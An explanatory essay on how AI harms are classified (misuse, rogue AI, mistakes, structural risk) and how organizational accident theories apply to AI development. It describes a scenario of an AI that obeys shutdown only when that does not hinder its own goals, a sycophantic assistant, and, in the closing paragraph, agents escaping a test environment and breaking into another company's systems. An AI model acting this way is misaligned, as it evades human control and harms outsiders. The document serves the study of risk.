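# Harms from AI that are neither misuse nor deliberate rebellion

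## The split between misuse and rogue AI, and what it leaves out

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly distinguish harms in which a person uses an AI system to do damage from harms in which an AI system turns against the people who run it. Many harms fit neither category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists the case of a chatbot that was answering questions about fares and cited a discount for bereaved passengers when no such discount existed. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive the customer or that the chatbot had turned against its operator.

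The split between misuse and rogue AI still shapes public argument. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, eight speakers say the danger is human misuse, not autonomous machines. Four say the real risk is that institutions will deploy AI at scale and worsen existing social and economic problems.

Misuse means a person knowingly uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by faking a voice for a phone scam. A rogue AI knowingly acts against the wishes of the people who run it, in pursuit of its own aim. Misalignment is broader and covers any mismatch between what an AI system tends to do and what its developers or users want. An assistant that has learned to agree with whatever its user believes is misaligned, because its developers wanted honest answers, but it is not rogue.

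"Accident" is the least precise of these words. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for example because the designers specified the wrong objective. By that definition, the invented fare and a rogue AI's behavior are both accidents, because the designers intended neither.

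Structural risk comes from the incentives and interactions among many actors, so changing one person or system would not remove it. The terms "misuse" and "rogue AI" leave little room for it because they direct attention to a single actor and what that actor wanted. They belong to what may be called the actor-based framework, the view that the best way to sort and predict AI harms is to ask which person or AI system wanted the outcome.

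### The argument from structure

The word "structural" entered the discussion largely through a short essay from February 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that discussions of misuse and accidents tend to focus on the last step of a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This focus leads to remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain often goes back much further, and its earlier steps offer more opportunities to intervene.

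Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of war in 1914 as an illustration. Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and all at once. On one prominent reading, this helped push states into a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as designed, and no one misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but their argument requires only that a technology could work as intended and still leave cautious people with worse choices.

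AI can change people's incentives. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state gather and process enough data to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing them. It then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. A resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons. The essay leaves open how plausible this is. It also mentions milder cases, such as AI that favours big companies and so leads to monopoly.

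Existing incentives, in turn, shape how people build and use AI. Commentators first blamed the fatal Uber crash of 2018 on the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace it to career and market pressure on Uber's engineers. Armies face similar pressure, and an official who fully understands the risk of accidents may accept it anyway. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

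Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. People who describe a danger as misuse assume it would fall if a malicious person lost the motive or the means, and people who describe it as an accident assume it would fall if an engineer were more careful. When a risk is structural, changing one agent's behaviour leaves it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

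The test works better on a kind of risk than on a single event. If the chatbot's operator had checked its answers about fares, that passenger would have heard the truth, so the event does not count as structural. But if every competitor is also using unreliable chatbots to save money, one company's care hardly changes how often customers hear falsehoods. Similarly, where thousands of people can fake a voice, arresting one swindler barely reduces fraud, so a good deal of misuse is also structural. This overlap is consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view, because they proposed a perspective to use alongside the other two rather than a separate category for leftover harms.

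If no single agent can lower the risk, someone has to change the behaviour of many agents together. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability. Between countries there is no higher authority, so the essay puts much weight on shared norms and institutions, and on involving historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

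Later in 2019, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues) described a scenario in which an AI forecast leads to harm although nobody lies or miscalculates. The system predicts that in five years maize yields will drop by 20 per cent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. Growers hoard their stocks, prices jump, and the roughly 820 million people who already lack secure food suffer most. A powerful country might even annex a neighbour's farmland. The scenario is invented, though large maize exporters did ban exports during the food crisis of 2008. The paper concluded that no individual can be held accountable for the broader damage in such cases, which others later found troubling.

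### Where current classifications draw the lines

By the mid-2020s, AI companies and governments were using the extra category in their planning documents, though under different names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe, by then at the company, is a co-author.

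They distinguish four areas of risk. In misuse, the user tells the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from dynamics among multiple people, organisations or AI systems. The one-agent test applies again here, to AI systems as well as people. A harm counts as structural only if no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it.

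Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use broadly to cover any reason for an output that lies inside the system or its training, whether or not the system could put it into words. A lending model that has learned a bias against a minority is therefore misaligned. An assistant that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. Their overview chart gives the driver of misalignment as an AI that is an adversary, which fits a rogue AI but hardly fits the lending model.

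The paper also describes structural risk in two ways that do not quite match. One is the test above. The other adds that the cause develops slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Suppose that trading programs from a dozen firms react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. If no single firm could have prevented the collapse, it passes the test, but it happens far too quickly to fit the second description. The paper does warn that its four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A developer who deliberately uses its own system to harm the public falls outside all four, because the paper defines misuse as going against the developer's intent.

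The paper then deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to prevent most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This division of labour implies nothing about the size of the risks. It is also harder to maintain than it looks, because structural pressures can put an AI in a position to make a harmful mistake. For example, Shah and colleagues think military use is one of the two settings in which a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm, because competitive pressure could lead armies to deploy AI despite the dangers.

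Bengio and colleagues use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, so the invented bereavement fare shares a category with an AI system that escapes all human control. Systemic risks arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisational practices or social structures. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.)

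| | A person intends harm | A system acts against its makers' wishes | A system errs unknowingly | Many actors contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structural perspective |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Malfunctions (reliability) | Mostly systemic risks |

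The "mostly" in the last cell matters because Bengio and colleagues place only some of these problems under systemic risks. They include over-reliance on AI for decisions there, but they put failures among interacting AI agents under malfunctions and treat pressure to put speed ahead of safety as one of the obstacles to managing risk. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who goes straight to the pages on systemic risk will miss a large part of what worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

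Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks by what comes first in the causal chain. An antecedent structural cause is a circumstance that leads people to handle AI dangerously, such as when a company releases an untested model because a rival is close behind. An antecedent AI system cause starts with the technology and affects society, as when AI makes it easier to find hidden nuclear weapons and so destabilizes deterrence. In a deleterious feedback loop, each effect feeds the next. In one example, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research deepened American distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up China's own chip production. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the forces behind all such dynamics.

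Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, since every step in a loop is both cause and effect. The bigger problem seems to be that the "AI system cause" category is too broad. Its examples include the use of AI to design a bioweapon, which is misuse by any definition. Such a broad category can remind analysts to look for earlier causes, but they cannot use it to tell which harms would still occur if one actor changed.

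### The quarrel over "accident"

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the sharpest attack on the older vocabulary. It concerns existential risks ("x-risks"), such as human extinction. Krueger thinks that structural risk is most of the problem. He expects AI to be deployed recklessly, with little regard for harm to others, and considers this the default for any such technology without regulation. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the developers, because it suggests that no one could have predicted it, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

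Several of those who replied rejected Krueger's reading of "accident". John Wentworth associated the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, which was how he understood industry to use it. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he worried that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

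Shah's suspicion has some basis, given what Schim van der Loeff and colleagues had concluded about accountability. But blame and prevention are separate questions. An executive who cuts corners because rivals do is still to blame, even if any replacement would have done the same.

Other replies defended the concepts, whatever they were called. Byrnes wanted a way to tell newcomers that people could switch on a lethal AI without wanting anyone dead, which he had found many listeners slow to believe. A commenter called zeshen argued that the categories need different remedies, and used guns as an analogy. Safety protocols help when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, legislation and security help against school shootings, and better international relations help against war. Krueger replied that AI is nothing like guns and that the distinction is useful only in very limited contexts. Shah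 and colleagues later justified their four areas much as zeshen had, as groups of harms that call for similar precautions.

Byrnes gave the strongest counterexample to the dichotomy between accident and misuse. Two countries are at war, and the generals on each side want their AI to help them win, even if that means killing people in the other country and innocent bystanders. The combined efforts of the two systems kill all humans. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed with Krueger that the two categories make a bad dichotomy for existential risk. They still disagreed about intention. Byrnes saw a fairly solid line, with some edge cases, between what designers want from a system and what they never wanted. Krueger thought intentions were too incomplete to draw such a line with confidence.

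One of the people who had tried to define structural risk more cleanly later came to doubt the attempt. Harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from all three. Each harm could be labelled by the cause "mostly" responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and the labels may only confuse. The same person liked a legal scale that runs from intended harm, through known side effects, known risks and risks one should have known about, to accidents no one could have expected. This scale fits Krueger's complaint about blame fairly well, but it grades what one person knew, so it cannot show whether the risk would have been lower with someone else in the job.

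This doubt weakens the case for using structural risk as a category of harms. It is less of a problem for the one-agent test, which requires judging only what would happen if one actor changed course, without dividing the cause into shares. That judgement can be hard, but evidence can inform it.

A more practical objection is that structural risks are still mostly hypothetical. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 software tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. It describes the structural risks of these agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. Mistakes have already happened, and the study attributes them to agents that could take irreversible actions, such as sending emails or changing databases. The judgement about structural risks dates from March 2026 and covers only agents,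 not the older automated systems that run markets or welfare offices. People also tend to overlook structural causes, because the last step in an incident is nearly always visible and the pressure that led up to it is much harder to see.

Harm from AI that involves neither misuse nor rebellion could arise by three routes. The first is interaction between systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes harms from AI systems that all work exactly as designed, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that safe components can combine unsafely, a concern close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. The second is pressure to deploy, when a company or state expects to lose ground to less cautious rivals if it waits for better testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such competitive deployment as a separate pathway, alongside misuse and organisational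 failure. The third is step-by-step delegation. People hand decisions to AI a few at a time, each handover looks reasonable, and in the end they may have little say left. Some researchers call this outcome gradual disempowerment.

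## Theories of organizational accidents and what they predict for AI

Long before anyone argued over whether to call an AI harm an accident or misuse, sociologists and engineers had much the same argument about reactors, tankers and spacecraft. Their theories share the idea that the actions of the person nearest to a failure usually don't explain it well. They differ over whether anyone could have seen the accident coming, which affects how to prevent AI accidents. If nobody can foresee such accidents, better channels for warnings will achieve little, and the remedy is to build simpler and slower systems. If people usually do foresee them but someone overrules their warnings, it matters more who has the power to stop a launch.

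### Complexity, coupling and Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators knew the automatic system had signaled the valve to close, but no instrument showed them whether it had. Other readings contradicted one another. According to Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for this combination. They misunderstood the state of the reactor when they made important decisions, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and it had no detectable health effects.

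The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around this accident. He concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). His *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) explains this conclusion in terms of two properties that a hazardous system can have.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of failures to interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or understand at the time. One of Perrow's examples is a tanker on the Mississippi that grazed a submerged wreck. Oil seeped from the gash into the pump room, where the heat thinned it. It then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The two rooms did separate jobs but happened to be next to each other. By contrast, when a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, nobody planned it, but everyone can see what will happen.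 Perrow calls predictable or visible interactions linear, and he thinks most interactions are linear even in very complex systems.

A tightly coupled process has little slack. Its steps cannot be delayed, they must happen in a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. Spare supplies and staff are scarce, and any backup must be part of the design. In a loosely coupled process, people can stop, reorder the work or improvise. The difference is one of degree. At Three Mile Island, for example, staff improvised by using two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One failed rather quickly and the other ran for days.

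Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is going wrong, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work it out. When a system has both, small failures that each had a backup can combine and spread. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Adding backups may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. On one Ranger moon probe, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply before the probe arrived.

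Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams and railways are tightly coupled but mostly linear, and most manufacturing is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Universities, welfare agencies and research firms are complex but loosely coupled. A company developing AI is a research firm, so the chart gives little reason to expect a normal accident inside its laboratory. It gives more reason to expect one once the company's systems act at machine speed on live markets, networks or weapons.

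### Warnings that nobody acted on

Barry Turner, another sociologist, had given a quite different account of disasters in 1978, focusing on the years beforehand, when people overlook early signs of danger because of shared beliefs about what is hazardous. He called these lapses failures of foresight. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) borrow his word in *Unsafe at any AUC* when they say that disasters "incubate" over this long period.

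Diane Vaughan used the *Challenger* disaster to explain how competent people come to accept warning signs. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and for years engineers had openly recorded erosion of the rings. Because each shuttle came home, each flight seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

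Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a breach of a safety norm comes to look normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Barkett and colleagues write that a launch schedule that had already slipped several times had also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. She contrasted this with the idea of the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the danger and chooses the gain.

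Perrow thought Vaughan's account left out the most striking feature of the case, which was that managers used their power to override the engineers' objections. He describes engineers pounding on tables while managers told them to take off their engineering hats and put on managerial ones. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote. Both accounts include a warning and a decision to go ahead. They differ on whether the people who went ahead had stopped seeing the danger or had the rank to ignore it, and meeting minutes often won't show which was true.

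*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that Perrow contrasted the normal accidents of his theory with the *Challenger* disaster, the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. He concluded that all three involved serious management failures and did not follow inevitably from the technology. Popular accounts often get this backwards. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a notice of the book's new edition, presented the same three disasters as perfect confirmation of his warnings.

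An ignored warning supports Turner and Vaughan and counts against a strict reading of Perrow. Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. That condition is not met if a manager read a memo describing the failure and overruled its author.

A looser reading of Perrow's theory gives pressure a larger role. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a risky passage through the Scilly Isles to save about six hours, because missing the tide would have delayed him five days. The ship ran aground and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow says that such pressure uses up slack and brings hazards closer together, which pushes a system towards the dangerous corner of his chart. On this view, a deadline can help cause a normal accident by tightening the coupling, even if nobody overrules a warning.

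Three Mile Island can be read both ways. Barkett and colleagues stress that the staff had got used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, so safety information never reached anyone with the authority to act. They offer this as a complement to Perrow's reading. Perrow accepted that such plants had inept managers and poor regulation but denied that these caused the accident, arguing that any complex system will have such faults.

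### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators set out to study organizations that ran hazardous technology and hardly ever had a serious accident. Their subjects included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electrical grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists the five traits that this school came to attribute to high-reliability organizations:

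- They are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, and they take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They resist simple explanations, and hire people who will interpret the same event differently.
- They keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing and why.
- They practise improvising, so that they can recover from surprises.
- They let anyone with the relevant expertise make decisions, and let any member of the team halt operations.

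The last trait addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought had no solution. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to debate, but complexity requires local discretion because only people on the spot can work out what is happening. The high-reliability school replied that an organization can centralize its goals and culture while leaving decisions to front-line staff.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the authority given to low-ranking sailors on aircraft carriers is less impressive than it sounds. The lowest-ranking sailor's authority over a landing is limited to aborting it, which moves the aircraft to a safer state and, with little other traffic nearby, rarely endangers anyone else. At a busy airport, the same decision can send an aircraft into the path of another one taking off. The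 high reliability researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could easily postpone flights in bad weather.

Their more basic complaint is that the school chose organizations because they had good records, then credited those records to the practices it found there. It did not study organizations with worse records, which may have had the same practices. The organizations it chose also had nearly complete technical knowledge and stable processes, which most competitive industries lack. AI developers lack both, since they release new systems every few months and cannot fully explain how those systems work.

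A study by Shrivastava and colleagues, which Williams and Yampolskiy summarize in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), tries to reconcile high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory by looking at how organizations change over time. High-reliability theory would describe the early years, when an organization has sound procedures and a safe record, and Perrow's theory would describe the last hour before an accident. In between, the safe record makes staff complacent, and they adjust the procedures to save effort, so nobody is ready when something suddenly requires close coordination. Scott Snook called this gradual departure from procedure "practical drift" after studying how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The jets, the radar aircraft and the helicopter units had each drifted from the written rules in small, sensible ways during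 more than three years of safe daily operation.

### Layers of defence and loops of control

James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is probably the best-known explanation of how accidents happen despite precautions. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that move and change shape over time. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

The Swiss cheese model is reassuring only if the holes are independent. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If one cause, such as cold weather, occurs one time in a hundred and disables all three, the plant is about as exposed as it would be with one safeguard. On *Challenger*, the primary O-ring had a secondary ring behind it, but when the primary failed, it led the secondary to fail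 too. Leveson and colleagues write that the second ring also helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first one failed. Kroll and colleagues criticize the model for treating failure as random when it depends on how the whole system is put together.

The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed explaining accidents in terms of control rather than failures. In her framework, STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller needs a model of the process to choose an action, and many accidents happen because that model no longer matches reality. The same arrangement applies at higher levels, where managers control operators and regulators control companies.

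This theory accounts for accidents in which nothing breaks. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced an expected burst of noise in a sensor. The software interpreted the noise as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, causing the craft to crash. Leveson and colleagues find the same pattern in human decisions before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable made individually reasonable decisions without knowing how those decisions would interact. This pattern is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a structural cause.

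Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow because she treats complexity and coupling as things engineers choose. She argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and left large gaps between aircraft. Looser designs are usually somewhat less efficient, and organizations are often reluctant to accept that. Before the shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. But when Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's later exploration programme, they found, to the managers' surprise, that trying to speed up development did great harm to safety and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent. The gain was small mostly because of rework.

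### Can the theories be tested?

The theories are useful for judging AI incidents only if they lead an investigator to expect different things.

| Theory | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow: normal accidents | Small failures combined in a way nobody foresaw, too fast to stop | A specific warning that managers had overruled |
| Turner: incubation | Signs of danger built up for years and people misread them | A thorough search of the records that turns up no sign |
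| Vaughan: normalized deviance | People repeated a breach until it seemed acceptable | Managers who knew the risk was unacceptable and took it for gain |
| High reliability | The organization lacked several of the five traits | Frequent disasters in organizations that have all five |
| Reason: layers of defence | Weaknesses in several safeguards coincided | One failure that was enough by itself |
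| Leveson: control | A controller's model did not match the process, or nobody enforced a constraint | Very little, since the theory treats every accident as inadequate control |

Leveson's model is better regarded as a method for finding hazards than as a prediction. Perrow does make a prediction, but critics say that no evidence could refute it, because a defender can take any accident as evidence that the system was complex and tightly coupled, and can say of any system without one that its accident has not happened yet. Perrow acknowledges part of the problem in a footnote, where he admits that he may have judged how complex and coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which he calls a "possible circularity".

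Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with accident records. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, although both belong to Perrow's most dangerous group. Mining is much lower on the chart and has always killed many people. This is a fair objection to using the chart to rank danger, but it is weaker as a refutation of Perrow, because he was predicting only normal accidents, and a miner crushed by a reversing bulldozer did not die in one. Leveson and colleagues also class refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing with a high accident rate, but Perrow's chart puts chemical plants in the dangerous group, so a high rate there supports him.

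Researchers could test a version of the theory by comparing similar plants to see whether the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents of Perrow's kind. They would have to measure both properties before looking at the accidents. Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, and colleagues compared refineries, and Perrow praised their work. The largest and most complex refineries in their sample were also the oldest. They had grown through some 70 years of additions, which nobody working there could fully remember. Perrow thought that computer programs grow in a similar way.

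Turner and Vaughan face a different objection, which is that warnings are easier to spot in hindsight. After a disaster investigators read every memo, and in a large organization somebody has usually worried about nearly everything. Perrow made this point in defence of operators, whose mistakes become obvious only once the outcome is known. Kroll and colleagues take the opposite position, calling it a misconception that disasters such as Bhopal and Three Mile Island were unforeseeable freak events. They say that people knew the hazards well and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. But they draw their examples from disasters, where the hindsight problem is worst.

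Part of the answer is to use warnings that people recorded before they knew the outcome. The night before the launch, the O-ring engineers gave a warning that named the part and the cause. Kroll and colleagues describe another case, at Silicon Valley Bank. About two and a half years before the bank collapsed, its own stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened its bonds, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. Hindsight did not create either warning, but it may make them look more exceptional than they were, because nobody has counted the equally specific warnings before launches that went well.

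Near misses help with this, since people report them without a disaster to explain, but they are not easy to interpret. In a false alarm at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, a faulty 46-cent chip changed the number of incoming missiles in a routine test message from zero to two. Bomber crews started their engines. In under three minutes, officers established that the alarm was false, because satellites and radar showed no launch. Scott Sagan collected many such episodes in the handling of nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues observe that they can be read as proof of either luck or sound defences.

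In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map and instructions from air traffic control. United Airlines, unlike TWA, had an internal programme for reporting hazards, and it had already warned its pilots about this one. Perrow uses the crash to explain why the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation the following year. The case also suggests that reporting made a difference, since both airlines faced the same hazard, though a single pair of airlines cannot show how large the difference was.

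The debate mostly leaves out organizations that showed the same signs and had no accident. Perrow pointed out the same gap in an article about mining deaths. Half of the dead had less than a year's experience in their job, but we can't interpret that figure without knowing what share of living miners were equally new. Suppose that nine in ten organizations that suffer a disaster had ignored a warning. If eight in ten of the others had also ignored one, an ignored warning is almost useless for predicting disaster. If only two in ten had, an ignored warning multiplies the odds of disaster by 4.5.

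Nobody in this debate offers the second figure. The high-reliability school picked organizations for their good records, and Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters. They say these cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in all five industries it examined (oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail). They take this as a sign that the process is inherent to organizations under competitive pressure. It could equally mean that the signs are so common that they predict little. Snook's case supports that reading, because the units over Iraq drifted for three years without harm.

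An ignored warning can help explain a past accident, especially if the warning was specific and recorded in advance, but it is a poor predictor of which organization will have the next one.

### How researchers have applied the theories to AI

Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems, even narrow ones, are prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes his reasons as the systems' complexity and opacity, the speed at which they interact, designers' need to balance safety against other goals, and races between developers. Opacity and speed fit Perrow's two properties well. Competing goals and races are features of the organizations developing AI, so Maas's "normal AI accident" is broader than Perrow's strict definition.

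Speed is the best-supported part of the argument. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, explains that automation tightens coupling by removing the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to step in. As an example of how odd software failures can be, it cites eight F-22 fighter jets that lost navigation, parts of their fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007.

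Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a rating scheme for use before an accident. An analyst picks something the AI can affect, such as a valve in a chemical plant, and estimates how long an error takes to do damage, how visible it would be, how closely people are watching and how easily they could correct it. The analyst also scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. Rating a system in advance removes the circularity that Perrow admitted to, but the scheme is still vague, and Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the line between simple and complex interactions is ultimately subjective. They also warn against assuming that an AI that explains its own errors will be safer. At Three Mile Island, for example, two pressure gauges disagreed, and the extra information added to the confusion.

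Dietterich took his lessons from the high-reliability school. He wanted people and AI systems to form a reliable organization, and he thought nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization could not be reliable. His example was face recognition by police in South Wales, which caught 234 people with outstanding warrants across 15 deployments at public events but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alerts were wrong. A team with time to check each alert could cope with that error rate, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. Dietterich also suggested that AI should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and be able to halt operations. Perrow would presumably have objected, since a monitor that can stop the system is one more part that can interact with the others.

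The software industry has some experience with reliable organizations. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, in which a company agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate in an online service. If a product exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features, and managers who override them face consequences inside the company. This works largely because the leadership commits to the limit before there is pressure to break it, but also because outages cost the company money. That incentive is missing when the harm falls on someone else.

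*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies Leveson's method to the risk that people will lose control of AI. Under this method, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to take it when needed, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Timing and duration look especially hard to get right when a person supervises a much faster machine.

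One of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios is a rogue AI, a system that has its own goals and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with them. Another is an operator who imposes no safety limits because regulators never set any. The method classes both as a loss of control, and analysts can use it to describe either without first deciding whose intention was to blame. The study covers only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI. Structural risks would arise in interactions among AI agents and in the layers of management and regulation above the operator, but the study analyses neither.

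The two most recent applications, both from 2026, concentrate on the organizations that build AI. Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think the field has failed to learn from earlier disasters:

- Organizations underestimate risk, for instance by treating a good benchmark score as proof of safety.
- Incentives reward growth and releases, and safety reviewers have no veto.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins.
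- Staff learn not to bring bad news.
- Safe components can add up to an unsafe system.
- Companies push responsibility down to operators and users, for example by putting a "human in the loop" who cannot really intervene.

These are plausible, but the list is flexible enough that Chernobyl illustrates three of the six. One of the AI examples also fits badly with the claim that people knew about the hazards beforehand. Developers of a model that allocated extra medical care used past spending as a measure of illness. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not noticed that their measure introduced it.

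Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms from the literature on normalized deviance: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They use "structural secrecy" to describe how the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Their main example of eroded oversight is the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the American aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers.

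The paper argues that AI companies now show all four mechanisms: they compete hard, take each release without a disaster as reassurance, separate safety teams from product teams, and write and enforce most of their own safety policies. As a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical, it cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

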